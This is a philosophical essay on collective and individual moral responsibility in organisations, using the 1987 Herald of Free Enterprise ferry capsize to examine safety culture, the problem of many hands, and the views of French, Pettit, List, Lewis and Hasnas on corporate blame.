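# Collective moral responsibility in organisations, and who answers for safety culture

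## Kinds of responsibility and the meaning of safety culture

Collective responsibility is responsibility that a group bears as one agent, separate from any responsibility its members bear. The idea matters most where an organisation does harm through carelessness spread over many people, so that no single person's fault looks large enough to account for the result. Philosophers, lawyers and safety specialists disagree about who should answer for such harm: the organisation, its members individually, the members with most authority, everybody, or one senior person named in advance. The same question arises about an organisation's safety culture, which is roughly the shared attitudes and practices that determine how much weight it gives to safety. Most organisations make no single person answerable for their safety culture.

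### The sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British car ferry, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded in and the ship capsized within minutes. The official death toll, in MAIB's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, is 193. (MAIB is the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, which Britain set up as a result of the accident.)

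The immediate failure was small. The assistant bosun, whose job was to shut the doors, was asleep in his cabin. Nobody else made sure they were shut, and under the company's standing orders the captain assumed the ship was ready for sea unless someone told him otherwise.

As well as blaming the crew, Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, found that everyone concerned in management shared responsibility for management's failure, and that "from top to bottom" the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness". The first finding is about shared responsibility, which several individuals bear for one outcome that they contributed to together. The second is about the company as a body, and sounds like collective responsibility.

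The criminal courts convicted neither the company nor any individual over the 1987 ferry disaster. An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases, and in June 1989 the public prosecutor charged the company and seven individuals, from the assistant bosun up to director level, with manslaughter. In October 1990 the judge, Mr Justice Turner, told the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants, including the captain. The prosecution then dropped its case against the chief officer and the assistant bosun, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*.

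*Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), a report by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, sets out the reasons. Turner accepted that a company could in principle commit manslaughter. But a company has no mind for a jury to examine, so it was guilty only if an individual senior enough to embody it was guilty too. This rule, known as the identification principle, governed such cases until April 2008, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Corporate Manslaughter*. Turner also refused to combine the faults of several people, none of them grave enough alone, into one grave fault of the company.

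That left the case against the individuals, which failed because the prosecution could not show that the risk was obvious. It had to prove that a defendant either gave no thought to an obvious and serious risk or saw the risk and ran it. The risk had to be obvious to a prudent person in the same line of work. Several of the company's own ships' masters testified that the danger of sailing with the doors open had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described the different precautions they took, but none said that the Herald's system had created an obvious risk. The Law Commission concluded that the prosecution might have failed even if the court had added the faults together, because the evidence suggested that the company's attitude was not unique in the industry.

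The Sheen inquiry also noted that no single individual at the ferry company had responsibility for safety, and saw this as part of what was wrong. This helped the company in court, because without such a person it is almost impossible to find the "directing mind" whose failings count as the company's. One commentator cited by the Law Commission concluded that the more diffuse a company's structure, the more easily it avoids liability. After a fire killed 31 people at King's Cross underground station in November 1987, the investigator similarly criticised London Underground because no one person there had overall charge.

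An official inquiry could find fault at every level of a company, and a criminal court could still convict nobody. Neither had to be mistaken, because they were using the word "responsibility" for different things.

### What "responsible" can mean

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" to distinguish the meanings of responsibility. The actor may be a person or an institution, and the occurrence may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. Someone can be responsible for an omission without being responsible for everything that followed from it. "Is responsible for" has four main senses, which the paper adapts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

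| Sense | What it means | On the Herald |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | A was a cause of O | The assistant bosun's absence was one cause of the flooding |
| Role responsibility | A's position carries a task or duty concerning O | Shutting the doors was the assistant bosun's task; overseeing safety across the company was nobody's |
| Legal liability | The law can punish A, or make A pay compensation, for O | The criminal court convicted no one of the deaths |
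| Blameworthiness | A deserves resentment, punishment or a demand for apology for O | The inquiry blamed all concerned in management |

Porter and colleagues call the last of these moral accountability. They distinguish it from authorship, which makes it fair to ask someone for reasons but is not enough to make that person guilty of anything.

These senses of responsibility build on one another. A person is liable or blameworthy for a result only if they were a cause of it, and blame also requires that they fell short of a moral duty or of the care that anyone owes to others. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Showing that the assistant bosun's absence let the water in does not establish that he deserves blame, and neither does finding the person whose duty it was to keep it out.

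People who skip these steps tend to blame whoever was nearest. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been negligent, pleaded guilty. She alone was held criminally liable, though investigators had documented serious engineering failures and, as Porter and colleagues add, the company had failed to instil a good safety culture. They use an existing term, "moral crumple zone", for a person in this position, because the nearest operator takes the blame for the wider system much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A junior seaman who slept through a sailing could easily be blamed in the same way.

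The four senses also differ in whether they concern the past or the future. Liability and blame are backward-looking, because they make someone answerable for something that has happened. Role responsibility is mostly forward-looking, because it is a duty to bring something about or to prevent it. A safety director appointed the morning after the capsize would have had forward-looking responsibility for every later sailing but no backward-looking responsibility for the capsize. A director who had retired the week before might have had backward-looking responsibility for the capsize but no forward-looking responsibility for later sailings.

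One answer to who acquires a forward-looking duty that nobody has assigned is whoever is best placed to bring the result about. This answer comes from *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, and is discussed in a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The reviewer objects that the best-placed person may have something more valuable to do. The objection has some force in a company. A managing director who stood next to a ship's doors could make very sure they were shut, but would be neglecting the rest of the fleet.

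### When someone is to blame

Philosophers broadly agree on the conditions for blame, though they word them differently. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, list three: agency, a causal contribution, and a reasonable alternative. A sleepwalker is not responsible for the mess he makes, because he lacks agency. Someone who had no part in President Kennedy's assassination is not responsible for his death. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by seriously risking her life had no reasonable alternative. Braham and van Hees assume that everyone involved knows the relevant facts. That assumption does not hold in real organisations, so knowledge must be added as a fourth condition, as it is by Porter and colleagues.

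We can apply the conditions to two people in the Herald case, the assistant bosun and a company director. The director here stands for any board member with the power to change how the ships ran.

Agency means being able to act intentionally, to plan and to tell right from wrong. The director had it. The assistant bosun is a harder case because he was asleep in his cabin and so doing nothing intentionally. Read literally, the definition would excuse him, as it would the sleepwalker. The natural reply is that he was awake when he lay down with a sailing due, and any blame he deserves is for doing that.

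The everyday test for causal contribution is whether the result would have happened anyway. By this test the assistant bosun clearly contributed, since closed doors would have kept the sea out. For people higher up, the test can give the wrong answer. Suppose two directors each vetoed a warning light on the bridge, and either veto alone would have been enough to block it. Neither veto made a difference given the other, so by the everyday test neither director caused anything. Braham and van Hees therefore use a weaker test, as do Porter and colleagues: a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. The first director's veto, the open doors and the captain's ignorance of them form a set that is enough to sink the ship, even without the second veto. If the first veto is also removed, the remaining conditions are not enough. The same reasoning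 holds for the second director, so both count as causes.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gives a further reason to reject the excuse that somebody else would have done it. If the excuse works for one official, he writes in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), it works for each of the others, and then no one is responsible. He adds that a person can be a cause of an outcome without being an important one. Which cause people pick out depends partly on what they were entitled to expect of the person. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig and still be one of its most important causes if he neglected his duty.

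The two cases differ in what each man knew. The assistant bosun knew what his job was, whereas the director could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had never crossed his mind that a ferry might put to sea with its doors open. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and he sets a fairly high standard for executives. Even if they did not foresee the particular lapse, it is enough that they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when people have strong incentives to finish a job fast. By that standard, the director should have known that seamen sometimes miss a call and asked what would happen next, though he did not have to predict that one man would oversleep. This moral standard is stricter than the one Turner was applying. Turner asked whether a prudent person in the trade would have seen the danger, and much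 of the trade had not.

The last condition is that the person had a reasonable alternative. Braham and van Hees stress that he must have been able to do something that made his contributing to the harm less likely, but need not have had control over the outcome. Without heroic effort, the assistant bosun could have stayed up or asked a shipmate to wake him, and the director could have required the captain to wait for a report that the doors were shut.

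On this view, both men are plausibly to blame, the assistant bosun for leaving the doors open that evening and the director for running ships on which one sleeping man was enough to cause a disaster. Thompson recommends this kind of precision. If the outcome is described broadly, for example as the environmental harm from an oil spill, it may be hard to name anyone who caused it. It is easier to name people if the outcome is described as the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling a well.

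### The problem of many hands

Most organisational failures involve many people. Thompson (1980) gave the resulting difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. Writing about government, he argued that because many officials contribute in many ways to a decision or policy, it is hard, "even in principle", to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He thought that the two usual responses, holding the person at the top or the whole group responsible, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to test each individual's excuses.

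Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart define the problem more strictly than Thompson does. In their definition, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it arises only when the group "can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome" and none of the individuals can. In Thompson's version, the responsible people may well exist but are hard to find. In the stricter version, even a perfect investigation would find a responsible group but no responsible individual. This version therefore assumes that a group can be responsible, which some philosophers deny.

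The Herald is a clear case of many hands in Thompson's sense, but probably not in the stricter sense, because Sheen held the managers responsible as well as the company, and the four conditions seem to support his view. The criminal trial fits neither definition well, since neither the group nor its members were convicted.

Even careful investigation leaves some harm that individual blame does not cover. Thompson, who wants to pursue individuals much further than most inquiries do, concedes that the harm may still exceed the sum of everyone's fair share of blame. A missed call and an unasked question are ordinary failings, and the blame for even a good many of them is hard to match to 193 deaths. At about this point Sheen used the metaphor of a disease to describe what would later be called a poor safety culture.

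### The meaning of safety culture

The term "safety culture" was less than a year old when the Herald sank. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The group expanded on the idea in 1988, and writers on nuclear safety took it up, though its meaning remained open to interpretation. The group settled on a definition in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), a report better known as INSAG-4.

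By that definition, safety culture is the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at nuclear plants receive, "as an overriding priority", the "attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA (1998) described the definition as widely known, and its wording has lasted. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a glossary entry on radiation protection, gives almost the same sentence from a 2016 IAEA document, with "protection and safety" instead of nuclear plant safety.

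The advisory group's definition covers both organisations and individuals, and both structure and attitudes. It includes the framework that management builds and how staff respond to it. "Overriding" has a practical meaning, because the group expected a plant's operator to declare that safety comes before production and project schedules where they conflict. The group also insisted that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically, so a ferry company could have a faultless written rule about bow doors and still have a poor safety culture.

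The group also recognised that attitudes are intangible, and thought every reader was likely to say they already did what the report described. It therefore looked for tangible signs from which an outsider could judge the underlying attitudes. Much of INSAG-4 consists of these signs and of questions for organisations to ask themselves.

It is still much harder to hold a person responsible for a culture than for a decision. A decision usually has a date, someone who made it and some record of the options, so we can examine whether the conditions for blame are met. A culture builds up over years from many decisions and from things that nobody decided. Thompson makes the same point about the structure of organisations: some of the people who shaped it have left, some who saw the defects lacked the power to fix them, and some who had the power did not know about them.

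The knowledge condition is the hardest to meet. "Culture is so powerful because it often affects our behaviour unconsciously," Caroline Pike, a safety culture adviser at the IAEA, says in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. If she is right, a bad safety culture gives its members an excuse that a bad decision rarely gives the person who made it. The longer people have worked in such a culture, the more sincerely they can testify that nothing seemed wrong, as the ferry company's masters did.

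Forward-looking responsibility raises a different difficulty. Porter and colleagues hold that a role's duties should be clearly stated and achievable by the person who has them. "See that the captain gets a report on the doors before sailing" meets this standard. "See that everyone in the company cares about safety" does not obviously meet it, because success depends on the attitudes of several thousand other people. Much of what sustains a culture can still be split into narrower duties, such as deciding who reports to whom, what the company rewards, and whether a ship may leave late for the sake of a check. A company can assign each of these to a named person, but it cannot give one person the job of being alert on everybody else's behalf.

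## The view that the organisation itself is responsible

If no single person can answer for a company's culture, the company itself may be able to. Collectivism is the view that some groups can bear collective responsibility and so can themselves deserve blame. Few collectivists apply this view to every group. Pedestrians in a shopping street have no way of making decisions together, whereas a company has a board, committees, written policies and people with the power to act for it.

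### French's argument from the decision structure

The usual objection to collectivism is that groups cannot form intentions, and that without an intention there is no action to blame anyone for. The philosopher H. D. Lewis objected more strongly in 1948, calling collective responsibility "barbarous" and arguing that only individuals can be guilty (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, 2005).

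In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French argued that a company forms intentions through its "corporate internal decision structure". One part of this structure is a chart of positions and levels, which determines who may decide what and whose approval they need. The other is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's own, including the policies the decision must serve. According to French, when people in the right positions follow the procedure and act on company policy, their separate acts become one act of the company, done for the company's reasons.

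Suppose a ferry line decides to cut the time its ships spend in port. The operations manager proposes it because he wants a promotion, the finance director signs the costing because she is tired of arguing, and the board approves it because company policy is to win traffic from rivals. The manager and the finance director may not care about rivals. Yet winning traffic is the company's reason for the change, and that reason is a better guide to what the company will do next than the manager's hope of promotion.

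A company also outlasts the people in it. Cooper (1968) pointed out in *Collective Responsibility* that a local tennis club is the same club as last year even though some members have joined and others have left. A statement about the club therefore cannot be about a fixed list of people.

Critics of French objected that companies seldom make decisions the way their organisation charts prescribe. This matters greatly for safety. If a company's manual requires the crew to shut the doors and the crew habitually fail to, then on a strict reading of French the failure is not the company's doing, because it goes against policy. Any firm with a good enough manual could deny responsibility for its habits. French makes it credible that a company can have intentions, but blame also requires an agent that can tell right from wrong.

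### Pettit's three conditions

In his 2007 article *Responsibility Incorporated*, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gives three conditions that any agent, human or not, must meet to be fit to be held responsible for a choice. The agent must face a choice between options that are good or bad, right or wrong (value relevance), have the understanding and evidence to judge those options (value judgment), and have enough control to act on that judgment (value sensitivity). An agent who wholly lacks the capacity for value judgment or value sensitivity is exempt from blame, and one who partly lacks it has an excuse.

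Pettit developed the account with Christian List in *Group Agency* (2011), and List defends a close variant of it in *Group Responsibility* (2019).

Value-relevant choices clearly arise in companies, such as whether a ship may sail or a drug may go on sale, but it is less clear that the company itself faces them, rather than the people in it. List counts anything as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and can act on the two together. By that definition even a thermostat is a very simple agent. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that groups have beliefs and aims only metaphorically, so that saying the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. List replies that economists explain what firms do, and scholars of international relations explain what states do, by treating them as agents. If social scientists cannot do without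 this assumption, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think it true. But the assumption must be indispensable and not just useful, since economists also find it useful to assume that consumers are perfectly rational, and few people conclude from this that such consumers exist.

A company can meet the requirement of value judgment more easily than it may seem. Its members can judge moral questions in their private lives, so they can also put such questions on the company's agenda and adopt a procedure for answering them. A release committee does this when it asks whether a product is safe enough for its users. A company is also at least as well placed as any individual to find out the likely effects of its actions. Whether a particular company has the capacity depends, as List says, on how its founders and managers have designed it.

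Value sensitivity is the hardest condition for a company to meet, because everything a company does is done by some person. If the captain controls whether the ship sails, there seems to be nothing left for the company to control. Pettit answers with the example of water boiling in a closed flask until the glass cracks. One molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. In his terms, the boiling "programs for" the break and the molecule "implements" it. In the same way, a company that rewards punctual departures and asks for no report on the doors makes it likely that some captain will eventually sail with them open. The captain and the company both have control, in different ways.

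List and Pettit argue that control is no more puzzling in a group than in a person, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we still need to know what control by a group amounts to. The philosophers Kendy Hess and Kenneth Silver hold that a group has control if it responds to reasons. Their view suggests that a company has the control that blame requires if it changes its procedures when crews report near misses. If the company ignores those reports whoever is in charge, we have grounds to doubt that it has this control.

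### The discursive dilemma

Someone who accepts all this may still suspect that a company's judgment is just the sum of its members' judgments, in which case blaming the company would be shorthand for blaming its members. Pettit replies with the discursive dilemma, a puzzle about voting that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described for courts with several judges.

For example, a committee of three might decide whether a company releases a product. The company's rule is to release it if and only if the tests were adequate, the safeguards are adequate and the benefit is sufficient.

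| | Tests adequate? | Safeguards adequate? | Benefit sufficient? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (3 to 0) |

Each member rejects one premise and so opposes release, but each premise wins by two votes to one. The majority views in the bottom row are inconsistent because the three premises together imply release, which every member opposes.

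The committee can vote on release directly and turn the product down unanimously, but then it has no reason to offer, since each premise has majority support. Or it can vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow. If all three members vote honestly under this premise-based procedure, the company releases a product that each of them thinks it should hold back. A member who saw this coming could vote against a premise she believes to try to stop the release.

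A company might reasonably use the premise-based procedure, since it often has to give reasons to customers, courts or regulators and may settle the questions months apart. If the committee approves the tests in March, the safeguards in April and the benefit in May, it has committed itself to release by June, perhaps without anyone asking the members what they thought of the decision as a whole.

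Pettit infers that a group's judgment is not a simple function of its members' judgments. Suppose a second committee uses the same procedure, and all three of its members oppose release because they think the tests were inadequate. Their company holds the product back. All three members of the first committee also oppose release, but their company releases the product. Knowing what every member thinks about release is therefore not enough to work out what the company will decide.

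The result still depends on what the members think about the premises and on the procedure they use. List adds that no democratically organised group can always follow the majority on each of several connected questions and still reach consistent judgments, so a group that wants consistency must sometimes depart from what most of its members think.

The dilemma shows that a decision can belong to the company and match no member's view, so "what the company decided" is more than a figure of speech, but it does not show that the members are innocent. None of the three would be responsible for the release if only people who voted for an outcome could be responsible for it. However, each of them voted for two of the premises that led to the release, and they may all have agreed to the procedure.

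### Why Pettit wants to blame companies

Pettit also argues, on practical grounds, that if companies were exempt from blame, people could arrange their business so that nobody answered for the harm it did. They could divide a dangerous decision into harmless-looking pieces, or keep the people who know about a risk apart from the people who can stop it. Some would do this on purpose, and others would drift into it because it was cheaper. The law at the time of the Herald trial rewarded such arrangements.

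List warns against taking this as proof of collectivism. It may be a pity that nobody is responsible for some harm, but it does not follow that a responsible group exists. In his example of a freak stampede in a town centre, the pedestrians, police and local government did nothing wrong, and wanting someone to be responsible does not make the crowd responsible. Pettit's practical reason therefore supports blaming companies that meet the three conditions, but it cannot show that they meet them.

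Some companies will fall short of Pettit's conditions for responsibility. Pettit thinks that treating them as responsible anyway can help them meet those conditions, just as parents often help a teenager become responsible by treating her as such slightly before she is ready. If the public and the courts demand reasons from a badly organised company, and criticise it when it has none, its members have a motive to set up the procedures that would let it judge and control what it does. But by Pettit's own conditions, such a company does not fully deserve the blame. The criticism is justified by the improvement it may produce, which makes it closer to training than to blame.

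List proposes a stricter rule for powerful organisations in high-stakes fields, which would receive a charter or an operating licence only after showing that they had procedures that made them fit to be held responsible. If the ferry company really was too disorganised to bear responsibility, he argues, the authorities should never have let it run ferries. He admits that the details would be complicated. The proposal has the advantage of applying before anyone is hurt, whereas a company that learns to be responsible by being blamed has usually already had an accident.

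### An organisation's duties and its members' share

Much of the harm careless companies cause comes from failing to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a group is responsible for such a failure only if it could have acted and it was reasonable to expect it to, usually because it had a duty to act.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins examines which groups can have duties in *Group Duties* (2019). Her later paper, *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, summarises her position that a group's decision-making procedure enables it to act and to bear duties. On her view, groups without such a procedure may have abilities but not duties. Bystanders on a quay might be able to rescue a drowning man by working together, but they have no duty as a group, even if each of them has one individually. A ferry company has a decision-making procedure, so it can have a duty as a group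 to make sure that its ships are fit to sail.

Collins holds, in outline, that an organisation's duty also gives each member a forward-looking duty to use his or her role, where possible, to help the organisation do what it ought to do. The manager who writes the ships' standing orders might have to require a report on the doors, while a clerk in the ticket office might only have to pass on a passenger's complaint.

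French cautioned that judgments about a company's individual members "do not follow necessarily from judgments of collective blame". He also thought it would be presumptuous to conclude from a company's guilt that its members are blameless, and he expected many of them to be responsible for harms that their group caused. We therefore have to examine each person's conduct separately. List suggests examining those who carried out the company's action, those who authorised it, such as directors and owners, and those who designed the organisation. They are responsible to the extent that they played these parts knowingly and voluntarily.

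### The objection that a company feels nothing

Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, argues that companies cannot bear one central kind of responsibility, because they have no experiences. He borrows David Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility. An agent is attributable if we can fittingly admire or disdain its character, answerable if we can fittingly be pleased or disappointed by its judgments, and accountable if we can fittingly be angry with it for slighting us. Baddorf accepts that companies can be attributable and answerable, but denies that they can be accountable.

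Baddorf's formal argument is that only things capable of conscious experience have minds, that only things with minds can be accountable, and that companies are not capable of conscious experience. The first claim is the most open to dispute. It rests on a theory in which unconscious states count as mental only through their links to conscious ones, and many philosophers instead define mental states by what they do. But Baddorf has another argument that does not need the theory. He says that someone who is angry at a wrong wants the offender not only to apologise and behave better, but also to feel something of what she went through. The widow of a drowned passenger might want this from a ferry company, but the company cannot feel anything.

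One reply to Baddorf's argument is that groups are conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent* defends this possibility, partly because the argument would otherwise threaten group accountability. Most collectivists do not take this view. List's *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2018) argues against group consciousness, drawing on a theory that links consciousness to how a system integrates information.

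Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess say that a company does not need to feel guilt as long as something else has the same effects. Guilt makes people aware that they have acted badly and moves them to apologise and change, and some internal disorder in a company could do both. For example, an internal investigation might disrupt normal business until the company puts things right. Baddorf replies that this is not enough for accountability. A gym teacher may embarrass a pupil who is playing badly, and the embarrassment may make the pupil notice his mistakes, apologise to his team and try harder, though he has done nothing morally wrong. Baddorf concludes that Björnsson and Hess have shown only that companies are answerable, which he already accepts.

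List thinks consciousness affects what we owe a company, not whether the company can be responsible. A company with no experiences cannot suffer, so we owe it no concern for its own sake, and it has only those rights that serve human beings or other creatures that matter in themselves. It can still judge and choose, which in his view is what responsibility requires. This position is consistent, but it does not identify a target for the widow's anger.

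Collins agrees with Baddorf that blame requires a capacity for feeling. Her own reason is that a sufficiently complex machine could satisfy List and Pettit's conditions, yet we would not blame it, because it could not feel remorse. She argues that companies can meet this requirement because their members can feel remorse for them. For example, a safety manager who joined a month after an accident might read the report and feel, as part of her job and from the company's point of view, that "we did wrong", even though she has nothing to be sorry for herself. Collins holds that this remorse is the company's, although the feeling takes place in the manager.

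This argument is ingenious, but it also implies that a university can feel humiliated when it falls in the rankings. Collins accepts that organisations therefore have some moral rights that do not rest on the interests of individual people. Baddorf's theory of mind conflicts with the argument, since it assigns the feeling to the manager alone.

For most practical purposes, we do not need to settle this dispute. Baddorf allows that we may disapprove intensely of what a company did, impose sanctions on it, and perhaps even be outraged that such a thing happened. His objection rules out anger that aims to make the company itself feel what its victims felt. An official inquiry can condemn a company, and a court can fine it, without that kind of anger.

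### A company whose fault is its culture

Collectivism may handle bad culture better than it handles any other fault. Baddorf himself observes that corporate cultures and structures can profoundly influence people in ways that are hard to attribute to anyone in particular, and that we lose something of moral importance if we blame individuals and leave the culture as it was. He thinks that attributability and answerability can supply what is missing. Attributability fits especially well because it concerns character, and culture is the closest thing an organisation has to a character. Someone who calls a ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, for example, is criticising its character.

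Collins's account also covers a case that French's leaves unresolved, in which a company's habits differ from its written rules. She counts a group's informal norms and expectations, along with its official policies, as part of its point of view. If everyone at a ferry line understands that a late departure is worse than an unchecked door, that is the company's attitude, whatever its manual requires.

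Ignorance caused by a bad culture is a weaker excuse for the company than for its members. List requires only that an agent have reasonable access to the relevant information, and a company can collect reports of near misses, hire an outsider or ask how other companies do things, as the Herald's owners could have done. The same ignorance may therefore excuse a captain without excusing the company, though the company has a better case if the whole industry is unaware of the same danger.

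A very bad culture is an awkward case for Pettit. A company may be so used to ignoring warnings that it can hardly judge risks any more, or act on its judgments. By Pettit's conditions it then has a partial excuse, which gets stronger as its culture gets worse. A collectivist can reply that the company is to blame for letting itself get into that state, as a drunk driver is to blame for being drunk. This reply works if the company was once able to do better, but not if it was careless from the start. List's licences would keep companies that were careless from the start out of business.

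If all of a company's directors resign after an accident, the company is still to blame for the culture they left behind, much as a tennis club remains the same club when its members change. The company also has a duty to repair that culture. The new directors take on a share of this duty with their jobs, although none of them deserves any blame for the accident.

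## The view that only individual people are responsible

Individualists hold that only individual people can be morally responsible. If a ferry company's directors all resign after an accident, any blame belongs to those directors or to particular people who still work there, not to the company. Although individualists deny that a company can be guilty, they can accept that companies exist, that companies should pay for the damage they cause, and that people behave differently in groups.

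### Why shared guilt seems unjust

H. D. Lewis wrote the article *Collective Responsibility* in 1948, when people were asking how far the German nation was guilty of the war. He called collective responsibility barbarous and took it as certain that nobody can be morally responsible for what another person does. If guilt spread through a group, he argued, its members would all be equally good or equally bad, and there would be no point in asking who had done what. A person would also become morally worse because of somebody else's choice, which Lewis thought "plainly preposterous".

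Lewis thought that collective guilt appeals to people partly because they confuse morality with discipline. A teacher who cannot find out who caused a disturbance may punish the whole class, and this may work because the other pupils then deal with the culprits. For similar reasons, the law proceeds against companies as if they were single persons, and victorious states demand reparations from whole nations, including infants. Lewis accepted that such measures are sometimes necessary, but their usefulness does not make every member of the group guilty.

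Lewis describes a burglary carried out by a habitual criminal and a reluctant novice. An acquaintance with a grudge against the victim supplies information, someone else covers the escape, and a receiver disposes of the goods. Lewis sees several crimes here, and holds that each person's guilt is proportionate to his own part. On his view, they share responsibility for the burglary in the sense that each person answers for what he contributed, but they do not all hold a single guilt in common.

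Lewis judged leaders in the same way. A prime minister who takes the blame for his chief of staff's mistake may lose office, but he does not become guilty of the mistake, and Lewis admired him for accepting the consequences. If he had encouraged or condoned the mistake, he would be guilty of encouraging or condoning it. So a chairman who resigns after an accident and says he takes full responsibility has not said whether he did anything wrong.

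These arguments are strong against the idea that every member of a group shares its guilt. They are weaker against collectivists like French and Pettit, who say that the company is guilty as a separate agent and that we must examine each member's conduct on its own. To answer them, an individualist has to argue either that no such agent exists or that we should not blame it.

### Whether a company does anything itself

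The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued that a company cannot be a morally responsible agent. Hasnas (2010) quotes his argument at length in *Where is Felix Cohen When We Need Him?*. In 1983 Velasquez set two requirements for moral responsibility. The act must originate in the movements of a body that the agent directly controls, and those movements must carry out an intention formed in the agent's own mind. A company has no body, so when it raises a price or sends out a ship, somebody has to sign a paper or give an order. On his view, only the people whose movements made up the company's act, or brought it about, can be responsible for it.

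Velasquez's phrase "brought it about" lets him blame a director who never went near the ship. But carelessness often involves no movement. The assistant bosun was asleep, and a director can be careless by never asking for a report on the doors. Velasquez could reply that people are responsible for an omission when they had a duty to act and could have done so. That is sensible, but a collectivist will say that a company also has duties and can act on them through its staff. If so, the first requirement does little to exclude companies, and the argument depends on the second requirement, about minds.

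French later replied that to intend something is to plan it, and that a company's decision structure produces plans. Velasquez answered in 2003 that procedures cannot turn a metaphorical intention into a real one, because real intentions are things a conscious mind can be aware of. This is again the unsettled dispute over whether responsibility requires consciousness. Denis Arnold, a business ethicist who defends corporate responsibility, proposed in 2006 that a company's intentions consist of its members' interlocking attitudes and the decision structure that connects them. An individualist could accept most of this description, since people do all the planning in it.

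A different objection concerns the voting puzzles that Pettit relies on. Moen (2023), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, argues that members can vote strategically and therefore control which attitudes their group forms, and that they are responsible for what it does.

The release committee described earlier, whose three members all oppose release, shows what this control might involve. By May, only the vote on the benefit remains. Members B and C think the benefit is sufficient, but either could stop the product by voting no. If they realise this and still vote yes, two identifiable people have allowed the release of a product they opposed.

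The members' control is limited. Member A already votes no in May, so she can do nothing more with her vote. B or C would have to vote against what they believe, which is a bad habit to encourage in people who judge safety. In a company of several thousand, few employees can see how separate decisions will add up. But A, B and C could all, more honestly, have pointed out that the procedure was about to release a product none of them wanted released, and asked for a different procedure.

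### What blaming the company would add

Hasnas, a professor of business and law, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether companies have intentions. He takes his method from the legal philosopher Felix Cohen, who in 1935 mocked a court for asking where a company "is" when deciding which state's courts could hear a case against the company. Cohen wanted judges to look at the practical effects of their answer. In the same way, Hasnas asks what would change if we held companies morally responsible. He says that doing so either permits us to punish them or does not.

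If it does not, blaming a company is harmless but adds nothing. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, ranked its traders by the money they brought in, gave the best of them large bonuses and fired the bottom 10 to 15 per cent. The system encouraged traders to ignore legal and ethical limits. Hasnas thinks that blaming Enron for this culture is only a shorter way of saying that a company's structure affects how its employees behave, and that its managers have a moral duty to maintain an ethical culture.

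Hasnas argues that if blame does permit punishment, the punishment falls on the wrong people. Nobody can imprison a company, so the penalty is always financial in the end. Customers face higher prices, employees lose their jobs, or shareholders lose value, though most of them had no part in the wrong. His example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. The leader of its Enron team pleaded guilty to obstructing justice, but it was the firm's own indictment for the same offence that destroyed it. Some 85,000 people in 390 offices lost their jobs, almost all of them personally innocent. The Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction.

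Hasnas grants that the threat of such punishment makes managers more careful. But he replies that punishing parents for their teenagers' crimes would probably reduce crime too, and we refuse to do it because it is unjust.

The Andersen case is good evidence that prosecuting a firm can ruin innocent people, but punishing individuals also hurts innocent people. Lewis observed that a man's family may suffer more from his execution than from the confiscation of his property. Hasnas can reply that the man at least deserves his sentence, whereas none of the people who bear a company's fine deserve it. That reply assumes that the company is not itself a guilty agent, which is the question Hasnas wanted to set aside. He also points out that companies already pay damages for harm their employees do, and the same people bear that expense. He must therefore object to imposing the cost as a punishment,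 not to the cost itself.

In a later paper, *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* (2017), Hasnas assumes that Pettit is right and companies are fit to bear responsibility, but still argues that we should not assign it to them, because doing so serves no desirable end that we could not achieve without it. If Hasnas's translation works for safety culture, so that "the company's culture was to blame" can always be restated as "these managers failed to look after the culture", individualists lose nothing by refusing to blame the company, though they do have to identify the managers.

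### The duty to repair rules and norms

One way to find the responsible individuals is to ask who could have repaired the company's rules and norms. Thompson argues that people who have the knowledge and power to correct a flawed organisation, but fail to do so, may be responsible for the harm that results, even if it is very large. He is not a strict individualist, because he accepts fining or condemning organisations and objects only to holding them *alone* responsible. But individualists can use his argument to blame particular people for harm that seems to be nobody's doing.

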